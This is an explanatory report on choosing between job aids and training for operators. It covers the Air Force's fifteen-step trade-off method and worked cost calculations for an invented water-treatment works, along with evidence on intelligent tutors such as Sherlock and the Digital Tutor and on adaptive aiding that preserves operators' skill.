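Analysts can use the same rules and still disagree about which tasks need training. An Air Force squadron that planned maintenance courses asked six questions about each activity, such as whether it was new to the trainees or mentally complex. A "yes" to any of them made the activity a possible training requirement. *Instructional Systems Development Automation* (Howard, Diel and colleagues, 1991) reports that analysts applied the rules inconsistently because an activity that seemed new to one did not seem new to another. The squadron wrote software that presented the same questions to every analyst. This made the process more uniform, but each analyst still had to judge what was new.

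### The fifteen steps

The Air Force programme combined rules, models and simulations in one procedure with six activities and 15 steps.

| Activity | Steps |
|---|---|
| Identify the tasks | 1. Understand the job, the equipment and the people. 2. Break the job into smaller tasks. |
| Assess the people | 3. Assess their limitations, abilities and preferences. |
| Determine the alternatives | 4. List training methods that could help. 5. List aids that could help. |
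| Formulate the trade-offs | 6. Make the obvious choices. 7. Group the choices that affect one another. |
| Analyse the trade-offs | 8. Choose measures of performance. 9. Choose a model that predicts them. 10. Decide how the model represents the person. 11. If necessary, represent learning. 12. Run the model. 13. Interpret the results. |
| Integrate the trade-offs | 14. Compile the assumptions and consequences. 15. Form sets of choices that are consistent with one another. |

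An analyst need not follow this order strictly and may repeat some steps several times. The invented water-treatment plant, where an operator may have to take over chlorine dosing at night, illustrates the steps.

**Tasks and people (steps 1 to 3).** The analyst must choose how finely to divide the job. "Look after the chlorine" is too broad, because almost any human weakness could affect it. "Press the key that opens the dosing menu" is too narrow, because the analyst would be designing a screen before deciding whether to have an aid. "Test a water sample by hand" is about right, because the analyst can see that operators are likely to forget the order of the steps, which points to particular remedies.

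In steps 4 and 5, the analyst uses experts' guidelines or experimental results to find remedies that match the weakness found in step 3, such as a monthly practice session or an illustrated card kept with the test kit. Practical constraints also matter, but Zenyuh and colleagues warn that applying them too early can rule out good options.

**Steps 6 and 7 (the obvious and the connected choices).** If the works already uses cards for similar tests, a card for the chlorine test is an obvious choice. Starting up a process plant also suits an aid, because people do it rarely and tend to lose the skill. In *Exploring the Usefulness of Two Variants of Gaze-Guiding-Based Dynamic Job Aid*, Kluge, Greve and colleagues (2014) designed an aid that uses visual cues to direct the operator's gaze during a start-up.

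The analysis includes even obvious choices because they can affect others. Operators who have a card for the test need less practice at it and can spend more time deciding what to do if the sample and the screen disagree. The analyst might therefore consider the test, the comparison with the screen and the dose correction together, since one simulator exercise can cover all three.

**In steps 8 to 13, the analyst compares the options.** At the works, suitable measures might be the time taken to restore the dose and the share of emergencies handled successfully. The analyst needs a model that can predict these measures from the available data. If the only choice is between two aids, the analyst can assume the same operator skill throughout. If training is an option, the assumed skill has to change with it, and the analyst may need a learning curve showing how performance improves with practice.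 The analyst then repeats the calculation with different assumptions to see whether the answer changes.

Steps 14 and 15 combine the choices into a consistent plan. For example, the analyst may have justified the card by assuming one operator on duty, and justified less simulator practice by assuming two. The analyst would have to settle on one number before recommending both. Somebody else usually makes the final decision, so the analyst recommends a plan and writes down the reasons and assumptions behind it.

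*Conceptual design of a computational environment for analyzing tradeoffs* (1991) reviews the available methods and models for this kind of analysis and applies them to a larger example. The basic comparison can be much simpler, as the next example shows.

### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an operator with a working aid handles 98 per cent of emergencies successfully. Without the aid, the success rate is 85 per cent for an operator who trains regularly and 40 per cent for one who does not. The 85 per cent rate holds only if the employer schedules enough practice to make up for skill fade.

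Availability, written as *a* below, is the share of emergencies in which the aid works. The chances of success are:

- aid alone: 0.98 × *a* + 0.40 × (1 − *a*)
- training alone: 0.85
- both: 0.98 × *a* + 0.85 × (1 − *a*)

If the aid works in 90 per cent of emergencies, the chance of success with the aid alone is 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.922. With both the aid and training, it is 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.967.

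Now suppose the employer expects 500 emergencies over ten years. Over that time the aid would cost £6 million and the training £10 million.

| Option | Cost | Success if the aid works in 90% of emergencies | Expected failures | Success if it works in 60% | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | £0 | 0.400 | 300 | 0.400 | 300 |
| Aid alone | £6 million | 0.922 | 39 | 0.748 | 126 |
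| Training alone | £10 million | 0.850 | 75 | 0.850 | 75 |
| Both | £16 million | 0.967 | 16.5 | 0.928 | 36 |

At 90 per cent availability, the aid alone is cheaper and more effective than training alone. At 60 per cent, it is still cheaper but leads to 51 more failures. The aid alone is more effective only when its availability exceeds (0.85 − 0.40) ÷ (0.98 − 0.40), or about 78 per cent.

Doing both always gives the fewest failures here, but may not be worth the money. At 90 per cent availability, adding training to the aid costs £10 million and reduces expected failures from 39 to 16.5, which works out at roughly £440,000 per failure avoided. The employer should add the training if a failure does more harm than that, counting injuries as well as damage.

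The aid alone would avoid most of the failures for about £23,000 each, but adding the training would cost far more than £100,000 for each further failure avoided. An employer that values avoiding a failure at £100,000 might still think the full package worthwhile if it looked only at the average cost, because the package avoids 283.5 failures for £16 million compared with doing nothing, or about £56,000 each.

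At 60 per cent availability, the same employer should choose training alone. It avoids 51 more failures than the aid alone and costs £4 million more, or about £78,000 per additional failure avoided. Adding the aid to the training would avoid another 39 failures at about £154,000 each. The best option therefore depends on both availability and the harm of a failure.

How often the aid must work to equal training also depends on the other inputs. If the success rate with a working aid were 90 per cent instead of 98, the aid would need to work in 90 per cent of emergencies. If training raised unaided success only to 75 per cent, the aid would need to work in about 60 per cent.

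The calculation also assumes that trained and untrained people do equally well with a working aid. In Zambia, trained volunteers did better with the same aid. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a different pattern among people who checked facts with an AI system's help. As they gained practice, their unaided accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent, and the AI's help stopped improving their results. An employer should therefore test the aid and the training together where it can, instead of estimating their combined effect from separate trials.

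### When one fault disables the automation and the aid

Even if a supplier accurately reports that an aid works 99 per cent of the time, it can be much less reliable in an emergency, because the fault that caused the emergency may also stop the aid. For instance, a power cut could shut down both the dosing controller and the screen that displays the emergency procedure.

If one emergency in three comes from a fault that also disables the aid, and the aid works in 99 per cent of the others, it works in only 66 per cent of all emergencies (0.99 × 2/3). The table shows how much the supplier's figure would mislead the employer.

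| | Using the supplier's 99% | Using the true 66% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures with the aid alone | 13 | 109 |
| Expected failures with both | 11 | 32 |
| Cost of training for each failure it avoids | £4.4 million | £131,000 |

With the correct figure, even training alone leads to fewer failures than the aid alone (75 compared with 109), whereas the supplier's figure makes training look like a waste of money. If every emergency disabled the aid, the employer would depend entirely on the operators' unaided skill.

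An aid can also give wrong advice instead of none. The AI system at the water-treatment works might recommend a chlorine target based on readings from the same faulty sensor that misled the controller. Suppose the aid still works in 66 per cent of emergencies and gives convincing but wrong advice in the rest. Suppose also that when the advice is wrong, untrained operators usually follow it and succeed only 5 per cent of the time, while trained operators sometimes spot the error and succeed 60 per cent of the time.

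The aid alone now gives a success rate of about 66 per cent. Combined with training, it gives 85 per cent (0.98 × 0.66 + 0.60 × 0.34), the same as training alone. The employer would have spent £6 million on an aid that helps in most emergencies but does enough harm in the others to cancel the benefit.

The analyst can find shared faults by listing, for each way the automation might fail, what the aid would lose at the same time, including power, sensors, network connections and software. Making the aid independent of these may cost less than extra training. For example, a printed card still works in a power cut, and a hand test does not use the sensor. However, the emergencies that disable an aid may also be harder than average, so trained people may succeed less than 85 per cent of the time.

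### Missing data and inconsistent task lists

The programme tested its method on two Air Force specialties. *Job Aiding/Training Tradeoff Decision Methodology and Prototype Support System*, a conference paper by Zenyuh, Frey and colleagues, describes these trials and a prototype computer system that took the user through each step. The developers concluded that the method could support accurate analyses that other people could check. But they were judging their own method, and the paper describes no comparison between the method's recommendations and how people later performed.

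The data were hard to get. An analyst needed facts about tasks, people and equipment, an understanding of the particular situation, and experts' rules for choosing between options. The facts were spread across a survey database, regulations, course plans and technical manuals, some of which existed only on paper. Every time analysts had to convert data or fill in a gap, the results became less useful.

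The task lists were also inconsistent. In the Air Force's occupational database, filling in a form and finding a fault in a propulsion system each counted as one task. The database had no standard for how long a task should take or how many activities it should include. Zenyuh and colleagues considered common definitions essential for different planning models to share information.

The meaning of a success rate depends on how much work counts as one task. If people succeed at a whole repair 98 per cent of the time, they fail once in 50 attempts. But if the repair consists of 20 tasks, each with a 98 per cent success rate, and errors are independent, they complete the repair without an error only about 67 per cent of the time (0.98^20). An analyst who compared the two 98 per cent rates without checking what each task covers could recommend an aid for the wrong job.

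Even good records leave some uncertainty. Suppose an employer has records of 50 emergencies, and the aid worked in 45. The best estimate of its availability is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 78 to 97 per cent. At the lower end, training alone would be almost exactly as good as the aid alone. The employer could get a better estimate by creating faults in a simulator that includes the aid and its connections.

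When data are scarce, starting from the break-even point is often easier than making a precise estimate. A manager may not know whether an aid works in 85 or 95 per cent of emergencies but be confident that it works in more than 78 per cent, the break-even point. That would be enough to choose between the aid alone and training alone, if the other figures are sound.

### Costs and the skill that the aid removes

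Zenyuh and colleagues called cost a basic measure that applies to every kind of work, but they based their analyses on performance and left cost and operational constraints to later research. An employer using the method therefore has to add its own estimates, including the cost of updating the aid, the time trainees spend away from work and the harm done by failures. It also has to consider who will pay, since one department may buy the aid while another trains its users.

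In step 11 of the method, the analyst can represent how people gain skill, and in step 15 the assumptions can include how well they retain it. But no step requires the analyst to check whether regular use of the aid weakens the skill needed when it fails. If it does, the 85 per cent in the illustrative calculation would be correct when the employer buys the aid but too high a few years later.

A good score with an aid does not show that an operator can do the task without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game in which they tried to hold as many discs as possible. Those with an AI assistant finished with an average of 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for those without one, but the assisted players had no reliable advantage in later rounds without help. Players who scored higher with the assistant tended to score lower without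 it (a correlation of −0.31).

Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found something similar with logic puzzles. People who had asked the AI for help did worse once it was gone, and their earlier scores had overstated their ability. Both experiments involved people learning or practising a new task, not experienced operators. Weaker players may also have relied on the AI more, so it may not have caused all of the difference. But an employer that used aided scores to estimate unaided performance could overestimate its operators in the same way.

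Suppose, in the illustrative calculation at 90 per cent availability, that regular use of the aid reduces trained operators' unaided success from 85 to 70 per cent. Expected failures with both the aid and training rise from 16.5 to 24. The training then avoids only 15 failures, at about £667,000 each, so it looks like worse value even though operators have become less able to work alone. Before cutting the training, the employer should find out whether different practice would restore the lost skill.

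Never-skilling could also lower untrained operators' success rate from 40 per cent to perhaps 20 per cent once those who learned the job before the aid arrived have retired. Expected failures with the aid alone would then rise from 39 to 49. If trained operators still succeeded 85 per cent of the time, training would avoid 32.5 failures at about £308,000 each, down from £440,000 when the employer bought the aid. An employer that had rejected training at the higher price might therefore need it a few years later, even though neither the aid nor the task had changed.

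## Building a tutor for operators

If the comparison favours training, the employer still has to provide practice on faults that hardly ever happen. An expert could sit beside each trainee and set problems, but few employers can afford that. Intelligent tutoring systems are software designed to give similar help.

### The parts of a tutor, and one fault followed through them

Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, list four parts that researchers have long treated as defining such a system:

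- **A model of the task**, containing the concepts and rules that experts use to solve problems.
- **A model of the learner**, which keeps a running estimate of what this person knows.
- **Teaching rules**, which choose the next hint, question or problem.
- **An interface** for the learner to work in. For operators this is usually a simulator.

The teaching rules work in two loops. The outer loop gives feedback on a finished problem and chooses the next one, and the inner loop gives help during a problem. Simpler teaching programs have only the outer loop.

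The faulty chlorine sensor at the invented water-treatment works shows how the parts fit together.

1. As in the assessor's exercise, the simulated screen shows chlorine on target but the learner's water sample reads low. The learner raises the target on the screen.
2. The task model includes the path of the sensor's signal, so the system can work out that the faulty sensor still controls the dose. It marks the action as a mistake.
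3. The learner may not realise that the controller uses the sensor, or may not know how to switch to manual control. This learner switched a pump to manual in an earlier problem, so the system lowers its estimate of the first piece of knowledge.
4. The inner loop offers a mild hint, which repeats the two readings. If the learner asks for more, it asks which reading the controller is using, and finally explains how to take the dose out of automatic control.
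5. The outer loop then sets a problem with a frozen pressure sensor, which tests the same idea on different equipment. In a later problem the sensor is accurate and the pump is failing, so that the learner does not get used to blaming the sensor.

Cognitive Tutor, a widely used system for school mathematics, makes the estimate in step 3 by a method called Bayesian knowledge tracing. Let *p* be the probability that the learner has a skill, *s* the chance of a slip by someone who has it, and *g* the chance of a lucky guess by someone who does not. The system revises *p* after each attempt:

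- after a correct step: *p*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*]
- after an error: *ps* ÷ [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)]

It then adds a small amount for what the learner may have learned from the attempt. Suppose *p* starts at 0.5, *s* is 0.1, *g* is 0.2, and a learner without the skill has a 10 per cent chance of acquiring it at each attempt. The mistake with the target reduces *p* to 0.11, and the allowance for learning brings it to 0.20. Three correct answers in a row raise it to 0.58, 0.87 and 0.97. A tutor that requires 95 per cent confidence would then move on.

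A designer with little money should probably start with the hints. VanLehn's *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* summarises about 20 studies of why human tutors are effective. It rates the evidence as strong for hints and feedback, but weak for detailed diagnosis and personalised choice of tasks.

### How operators' tutors differ from school tutors

A pupil solving an equation can usually take as long as necessary, mistakes do no harm, and the equation stays the same while the pupil thinks. Operators in an emergency have none of these advantages, and they may have had no recent practice.

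The best-known tutor for such work is Sherlock, which the US Air Force and the University of Pittsburgh developed for technicians who repair the electronics of F-15 fighters. The technicians connect a suspect unit from an aircraft to a large test station, which sends it signals and measures the response. Sometimes the fault is in the station itself. *Cognitive Technology Extends the Work Environment and Accelerates Learning in Complex Jobs* (Gott, 1995) reports that station faults are infrequent and occur more or less at random, so technicians learn from whatever breaks. *Success in Tutoring Electronic Troubleshooting* (Parker) adds that repair shops, whose priority is to keep aircraft flying, often give the hardest faults to their most experienced people. A tutor can present the rare faults in order of difficulty and skip the routine work between them.

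Interacting parts make an operator's actions harder to judge. Opening a valve may be right at one moment and wrong two minutes later, so the task model has to account for the state of the process. It also has to accept more than one good route to a solution. Sherlock's designers left most of the initiative with the technician, who could choose from up to five levels of hint. The mildest repeated what the technician had done so far, and the most explicit explained how to carry out the next step. Katz, Lesgold and colleagues explain in *Sherlock 2* that technicians using the second version could ask for advice about a whole circuit path or a single component.

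Sherlock did interrupt when a technician was about to do something dangerous, such as extending a circuit card without turning off a hazardous voltage. Tutors for operators need this exception because a learner who practises an unsafe shortcut may repeat it at work.

Hints are difficult to give when operators are practising under time pressure, because stopping the clock for a hint removes the pressure. Sherlock 2 suggests a way round this. It gave less coaching as the problems became harder and moved much of the teaching into a review afterwards, where technicians watched a replay of their own solution, compared it with an expert's and diagnosed their own mistakes. A tutor for emergency takeovers could likewise pause freely in early lessons, then run later ones at full speed and save its comments for the end.

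### When a crude simulator is enough

The first version of Sherlock had a crude simulator. The front panels looked much like the real ones, and technicians could set the controls and choose where to measure, but the simulator had no working model of the circuits behind them. The developers had entered every reading in advance. Technicians still learned a great deal from it, probably because finding a fault depends on choosing a measurement and interpreting the result, which they could practice as well with pre-entered readings as with calculated ones.

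The drawback is that designers have to anticipate everything the learner might do. With 30 test points and ten faults, they need 300 readings. If the learner can also set each of five controls to one of four positions, the 1,024 combinations raise the number of readings to about 307,000. Building a model that calculates the readings is then easier. Sherlock's developers planned to simulate a set of circuits in the second version, partly so that the system could generate new problems and hints.

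The right level of detail depends on what the operator is practising, as the water-treatment works shows.

| Skill | What must be realistic | What can be crude |
|---|---|---|
| Working out which sensor is wrong | The readings each fault produces | Appearance and timing |
| Correcting the chlorine dose by hand | The delay and size of the plant's response | The look of the control room |
| Noticing a change of mode | The actual display, with its small signals and competing alarms | The chemistry of the water |
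| Shutting down within a minute | The position of the controls and the speed of events | Readings the operator does not need |

A simulator that responded instantly to a change of dose could do harm by teaching operators not to wait. Bainbridge also wanted high-fidelity simulators for responses that people must make without thinking. Neither Sherlock trial compared a crude simulator with a better one, so the results show only that preset readings can be good enough for troubleshooting.

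### Two trials of Sherlock

Parker describes a trial of the first version at two Air Force bases. Researchers ranked 32 technicians by skill, matched them in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to use the tutor. These 16 spent an average of 20 hours on it over about three weeks, while the others continued their usual on-the-job training. In the main test, technicians talked through how they would find a fault, and the scorers did not know who had used the tutor.

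The groups started with similar scores of 56 and 53. Afterwards the tutored group scored about 20 points higher than the other group, and five to six months later it was still about 15 points ahead. Its members averaged 28 months' experience but scored about as well as technicians with 114 months. The test covered only the kind of troubleshooting that Sherlock taught, so 20 hours of tutoring is not equal to seven years in the job.

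Gott reports a trial of Sherlock 2 at three bases, with 18 tutored technicians, 23 controls and 13 masters who had about ten years' experience. The trial included a test on an invented piece of equipment that nobody had seen.

| Average score | Controls | Tutored | Masters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken test, first problem | 59 | 95 | 85 |
| Spoken test, second problem | 58 | 91 | 86 |
| Written test | 75 | 87 | 86 |
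| Spoken test, unfamiliar equipment | 55 | 82 | 91 |
| Written test, unfamiliar equipment | 72 | 80 | 88 |

The tutored group outperformed the controls by 0.76 to 1.27 standard deviations. It did at least as well as the masters on the familiar equipment, but the masters did better on the unfamiliar equipment.

The spread of scores may matter as much as the average to an employer that cannot choose who will be on duty when a fault occurs. On the first spoken problem, the standard deviation was 37 points among the controls and 5 among the tutored technicians. Nearly everyone who had used the tutor did well, while some controls must have done well and others very badly.

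Tutored technicians were also much less likely to swap components in the hope of finding the faulty one. However, they made no fewer unsafe moves than the control group, even though safety was one of the principles the tutor taught. Employers should therefore test safety separately.

### The Digital Tutor

DARPA, the US defence research agency, built a much larger system to train Navy recruits as information technology (IT) technicians. *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) describes its construction and five assessments. The developers auditioned experts by having them tutor a student for half an hour, and chose 24 to teach a 16-week course one to one. They recorded the sessions and based the software on them. Finding these tutors and running their course took about half the budget.

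The finished system has three main modules. One infers the learner's approach and possible misunderstandings from their actions. Another selects the next problem or question. A conversation module then prompts the learner to explain what happened and why, and calls a human instructor when it cannot handle the exchange. Unlike Sherlock, the Digital Tutor rarely gives a direct hint or a correct answer. Learners practise on the software that Navy ships use, and those who finish a topic early get harder problems.

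The final assessment compared 12 graduates of the Digital Tutor, 12 graduates of a 35-week classroom course and 12 technicians with an average of 9.6 years' experience at sea. Their commands considered the experienced technicians especially capable. Teams of three spent two and a half days on problems drawn from more than 20,000 requests for help from ships. The Digital Tutor teams solved about twice as many problems as the experienced teams and took fewer harmful or unnecessary actions.

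The difference in troubleshooting scores was 4.19 standard deviations against the experienced teams and 7.98 against the classroom graduates. These figures come from only four teams in each group and are measured against the spread between teams, so they are not comparable with results for individuals. An earlier assessment is more useful for that comparison because it tested learners individually, 20 after seven weeks with the Digital Tutor and 20 after a 19-week classroom course. The Digital Tutor learners averaged 27 out of 75 points for troubleshooting and the classroom graduates averaged 6, a difference of 1.86 standard deviations.

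The Digital Tutor's graduates did not clearly outperform the experienced technicians on every test. They did better in network design and worse in a security exercise, but neither difference was statistically significant. The developers had lost their security expert shortly after the human-tutored course began, and substitutes had taught much of the subject by lecture. Fletcher and Morrison suggest that this explains the poor security result. If they are right, the quality of the human teaching that a digital tutor copies matters a great deal.

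### What the averages say

VanLehn's 2011 meta-analysis grouped tutoring by how closely the tutor followed the learner's work. The table shows the average gain over people who had no tutoring.

| Kind of tutoring | Comparisons | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Software that responds to the final answer | 165 | 0.31 |
| Software that responds to each step | 28 | 0.76 |
| Software that discusses parts of a step | 26 | 0.40 |
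| Human tutor | 10 | 0.79 |

VanLehn concluded that the benefit of closer interaction levels off once the tutor responds to each step, though many researchers had expected it to keep growing. In ten direct comparisons, human tutors beat step-by-step software by an average of only 0.21 standard deviations. For an operator's tutor, following each action is therefore more important than discussing it.

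Kulik and Fletcher combined 50 evaluations that compared intelligent tutors with conventional teaching. The median gain was 0.66 standard deviations, enough to move a learner from the 50th to the 75th percentile. Tutored learners did better in 46 of the 50 studies. The two evaluations of the Digital Tutor had by far the largest effects, but they hardly affect the median.

The choice of test made a large difference. The median gain was about 0.78 in the 38 studies that used only tests written locally for the evaluation, and 0.20 in the nine that used only standardised tests. One reason may be that many evaluations tested almost exactly what the software had taught. But seven of the nine studies with standardised tests concerned one family of school mathematics tutors, so their weaker results may also partly reflect the product. Kulik and Fletcher also cite three reviews, all covering school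 mathematics, that found little or no benefit. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (Leite, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found an average gain of 0.27 across 18 studies in US schools.

A close match between test and teaching is less of a problem in job training. Fletcher and Morrison argue that if a test accurately reflects the work, a trainer should be free to teach in whatever way raises the score. This argument holds only for known faults. Employers also need operators to handle unforeseen ones, so some test problems should involve faults or equipment that the tutor never presented, as in the Sherlock 2 trial.

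### Tutors built on language models

Conversation was hard for the Digital Tutor's developers to provide, but language models have made it much easier. The largest of the recent trials is *StudentBench* (2026), in which 2,383 people received AI tutoring, human tutoring or none before answering questions from the GRE, an admissions test for US graduate schools. The gains from AI tutoring were statistically equivalent to those from expert human tutors, meaning any difference was reliably smaller than a margin the researchers considered important. In five of the seven subject areas, the best AI tutor did better on average than the human tutors.

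One AI tutor matched the human tutors and cost about half a cent per percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for the humans. In the mathematics sessions, faster replies were correlated with more messages, more correct practice and larger gains, although this does not prove that speed caused the learning.

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) ran a trial with 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools to test a model tuned for teaching. Pupils who worked with it on mathematics did at least as well on every measure as those who chatted with human tutors. But expert tutors checked each message and could rewrite it before the pupil saw it, so the trial tested the model together with a human supervisor.

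The school trial compared the model with human tutors and prewritten hints. Contractor and Reyes (2026) point out in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* that comparing AI with other active forms of help shows only how it performs relative to them, not how much it teaches in absolute terms.

Neither *StudentBench* nor the school trial involved operators, or equipment that changes while the learner thinks. A language model can explain why a sensor might drift, but it may not have information about what a particular plant's sensor is connected to or what the learner has just done. A safer design would keep the facts in a simulator and a task model that engineers have checked, and use the language model to phrase hints and discuss the learner's reasoning. VanLehn's results are also a reason not to expect too much from the conversation itself.

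### Authoring costs and simpler tutors

Foster and Fletcher (2002), in *Computer-Based Aids for Learning, Job Performance, and Decision-Making in Military Applications*, noted that intelligent tutors cost more to produce than ordinary computer-based instruction, but thought the larger gains might justify the expense. Fletcher and Morrison add that building tutors for complex skills may always require people who understand programming, the subject and teaching. They also cite an estimate that bringing a learner to the same level as the Digital Tutor does, through classroom training and seven years of work, would cost about 62 per cent more.

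A tutor costs less per learner when more people use it. The Navy trains about 2,000 recruits a year for this job, so a tutor that cost £1 million to build would come to £500 per recruit for one year's intake. A water company with 20 operators would pay £50,000 per operator. Small employers would have to share a tutor or build a much simpler one.

A simpler tutor may be good enough. Baker (2016), in *Stupid Tutoring Systems, Intelligent Humans*, points out that researchers once imagined tutors that would be as perceptive as a human teacher, hold rich conversations and learn how to teach better. The systems that large numbers of pupils use are much simpler. In ASSISTments, for example, a pupil answers mathematics problems, can ask for prewritten hints, and continues until three answers in a row are correct. The next morning the teacher can see which problems the class got wrong. Much of the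 intelligence comes from the system's designers, who have run hundreds of small experiments to find out which hints and formats work.

Baker is unsure whether this simplicity is a temporary delay in adopting better technology or a good alternative to it. Sherlock supports the second view to some extent, because its first version gave everyone the same problems in the same order and still worked well. The rule of three correct answers also led to the same decision as Bayesian knowledge tracing in the chlorine example. The two could disagree if the chances of slipping or guessing were different, but a small employer might reasonably accept that. It could start with a few dozen faults, preset readings and prewritten hints, and have an instructor review the mistakes.

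Simplicity is riskier in the task model. If the model contains an incorrect diagnosis, every operator will learn it. Experienced operators should therefore work through each problem before trainees see it, and engineers should recheck the model whenever the plant changes.

### From the tutor to a real emergency

The evidence is weakest on whether tutored operators handle real emergencies better, which is what employers most want to know. The Sherlock trials measured what technicians said or wrote they would do. The Digital Tutor's graduates solved real problems on real software, but in a classroom, without the other duties and distractions of a ship at sea.

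Some evidence comes from outside the classroom. Fletcher and Morrison cite a trial at sea of IMAT, a Navy training system for sonar operators, in which two days' training on a laptop version increased the area a submarine could search effectively by a factor of 10.5. They also describe an 18-week civilian version of the Digital Tutor, which 97 mostly unemployed military veterans completed. Six months later, all but one of those who looked for IT work had found it, at a median salary of $73,000. The veterans had no comparison group, and neither result concerns emergencies.

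Real emergencies are too rare for a single employer to settle the question quickly. An employer can get closer to an answer by staging unannounced faults on equipment that is safely out of service, with the usual staffing and alarms. It can then compare operators who have used the tutor with those who have not. The comparison should count unsafe actions as well as successful repairs, because Sherlock 2 improved technicians' troubleshooting without making them safer.

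## Building aids that leave users able to work alone

Operators spend a few days or weeks with a tutor, but they may use an aid on every shift. The aid's design therefore determines much of the practice they get once qualified. An aid may leave the operator to work out what is wrong, or it may give the answer and require only a click.

The table orders aids by how much of the thinking they replace, using the faulty chlorine sensor at the invented water-treatment works.

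| Aid | What it does | What the operator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Shows the sensor's reading beside the latest hand sample | Notice the gap, explain it and choose an action |
| Alarm | Sounds when the two readings differ by more than a set amount | Explain the gap and choose an action |
| Critic | Checks the operator's plan and objects that the faulty sensor would still control the dose | Make the plan, then decide whether the objection is right |
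| Recommender | Proposes switching to manual control and raising the dose | Judge the proposal |
| Automatic action | Switches over and raises the dose itself | Notice if it does the wrong thing |

An operator with only a display practises diagnosis whenever the readings disagree, but can miss or misread the disagreement. An aid that acts automatically avoids those mistakes but gives the operator almost no practice.

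### Norman's case for better feedback

Norman (1989) argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* that people blame automation for accidents caused by poor feedback. Norman thought the machines of the time had an awkward middle level of intelligence, able to take control in normal conditions but unable to handle every abnormality or keep the crew informed as a colleague would.

One of Norman's examples is a fuel leak on an airliner at 35,000 feet. As one wing lost fuel, the autopilot kept the aircraft level by turning the control wheel further and further, and nobody noticed. The second officer was feeding all three engines from one tank when he saw the level falling in another. He told the captain, who sent him to look at the wing and then saw that the wheel was cocked to one side. By the time the crew understood the problem, the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

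Norman then imagined that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have remarked that the aircraft needed more and more correction, and the crew would have started looking for the cause much earlier. The same applies to China Airlines Flight 006, where the autopilot compensated for the failing engine until it no longer could.

People can fail to communicate too. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer got no reply to his callouts, which was normal for this captain. In an earlier United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. Norman used these cases to show that a crew can lack feedback without any automation. They also make the thought experiment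 less certain, because working with another person does not guarantee early warning.

More alarms would not necessarily help. Norman criticised alarms that go off at a single fixed threshold, because they multiply and are often unreliable. He wanted continual, natural feedback about the state of the system, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide it well.

At the water-treatment works, a useful display would show how much the controller is adjusting the pump. A graph of the pump's output against its normal range could show signs of a drifting chlorine sensor hours before anyone tested a sample. The operator would still have to work out why the output had fallen, which would give them some practice at diagnosis.

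### Help only when the operator needs it

In 1988, Rouse described adaptive aiding, in which the aid helps only when a person's performance would otherwise fall short of what the job requires. The rest of the time, people do the work themselves, so they keep practising and know what is going on.

The designer has to decide what will trigger the help. *Specification of Adaptive Aiding Systems* (Andes and Rouse, 1992) describes two ways to estimate whether an operator needs it. The aid can measure performance, or it can use a model to predict how busy the operator will be and what they intend to do. Help can also be triggered by an outside event, such as a storm upstream of the works, regardless of the operator's state.

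Some measurable signs of trouble appear before errors do. In an experiment that Andes and Rouse cite, people searching for targets began taking longer to spot them about 20 seconds before they missed any. An aid that tracked this delay could have started helping before the first miss.

A model can predict further ahead, but it becomes less accurate when operators have a lot of freedom in how they work. A wrong prediction about whether the operator will do a task can leave the task undone or lead both the operator and the machine to do it. The aid could instead prompt the operator for this information, but responding takes attention at a busy moment.

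Once triggered, the aid can make a task easier (such as by smoothing a jumpy reading), do part of it (highlighting the valve that needs attention) or take it over (operating the valve). To preserve skill, the designer should choose the least help that keeps performance acceptable.

Designers also have to decide who turns the aid on and off. Andes and Rouse report that having an aid available can affect people's performance even while it is off, and that this effect may depend on who decides when to use it. They suggest that keeping the user in charge may improve overall performance. However, people sometimes overestimate how well they are doing, so an operator may ask for help too late. A reasonable compromise is for the aid to offer help when it detects a problem, and for the operator to be free to refuse it or ask for help earlier.

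Adaptive aiding may not preserve operators' skill at hard tasks. It helps when the work is hardest, so operators may practise only the easier part of the job by hand. They would then be least prepared for a difficult emergency in which the aid had failed. An employer that uses adaptive aiding still needs to provide practice on hard cases with the aid off.

### Returning a task for ten minutes

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether briefly returning an automated task to people would make them better at monitoring it afterwards. Participants used a simple flight simulator for three half-hour sessions. They kept the aircraft on course and managed its fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine instruments. Participants had to catch the malfunctions that the automation sometimes missed.

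*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) includes earlier papers from the same research group. In the first experiment, people detected more than 75 per cent of malfunctions when they monitored the instruments manually, but only about 32 per cent of those the automation missed when they were backing it up. The drop appeared after about 20 minutes. Experienced pilots showed a smaller drop, from about 70 to 55 per cent.

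The researchers then divided 18 non-pilots into three groups. One group monitored the automation throughout. The second took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In the third, people took over only if they had been detecting fewer than 57 per cent of failures. All three groups did poorly for the first 40 minutes. In the ten minutes after the automation resumed, the groups that had taken over detected about 60 per cent of its failures, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the group that had only monitored.

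The benefit faded over the following blocks, but a second manual spell, 20 minutes after the first, renewed it. An employer that repeated this pattern all day would have people doing the task by hand a third of the time, which would give up much of the gain from automating it.

These detection rates measure how well people monitored while the automation was on, so we can't infer from them whether ten minutes of manual work preserves a skill over months or years. The automation also failed often enough for the researchers to calculate a detection rate for every ten minutes. Operators who see one failure in several years may lose the benefit of manual work much sooner, because they have so few reminders of why they are watching.

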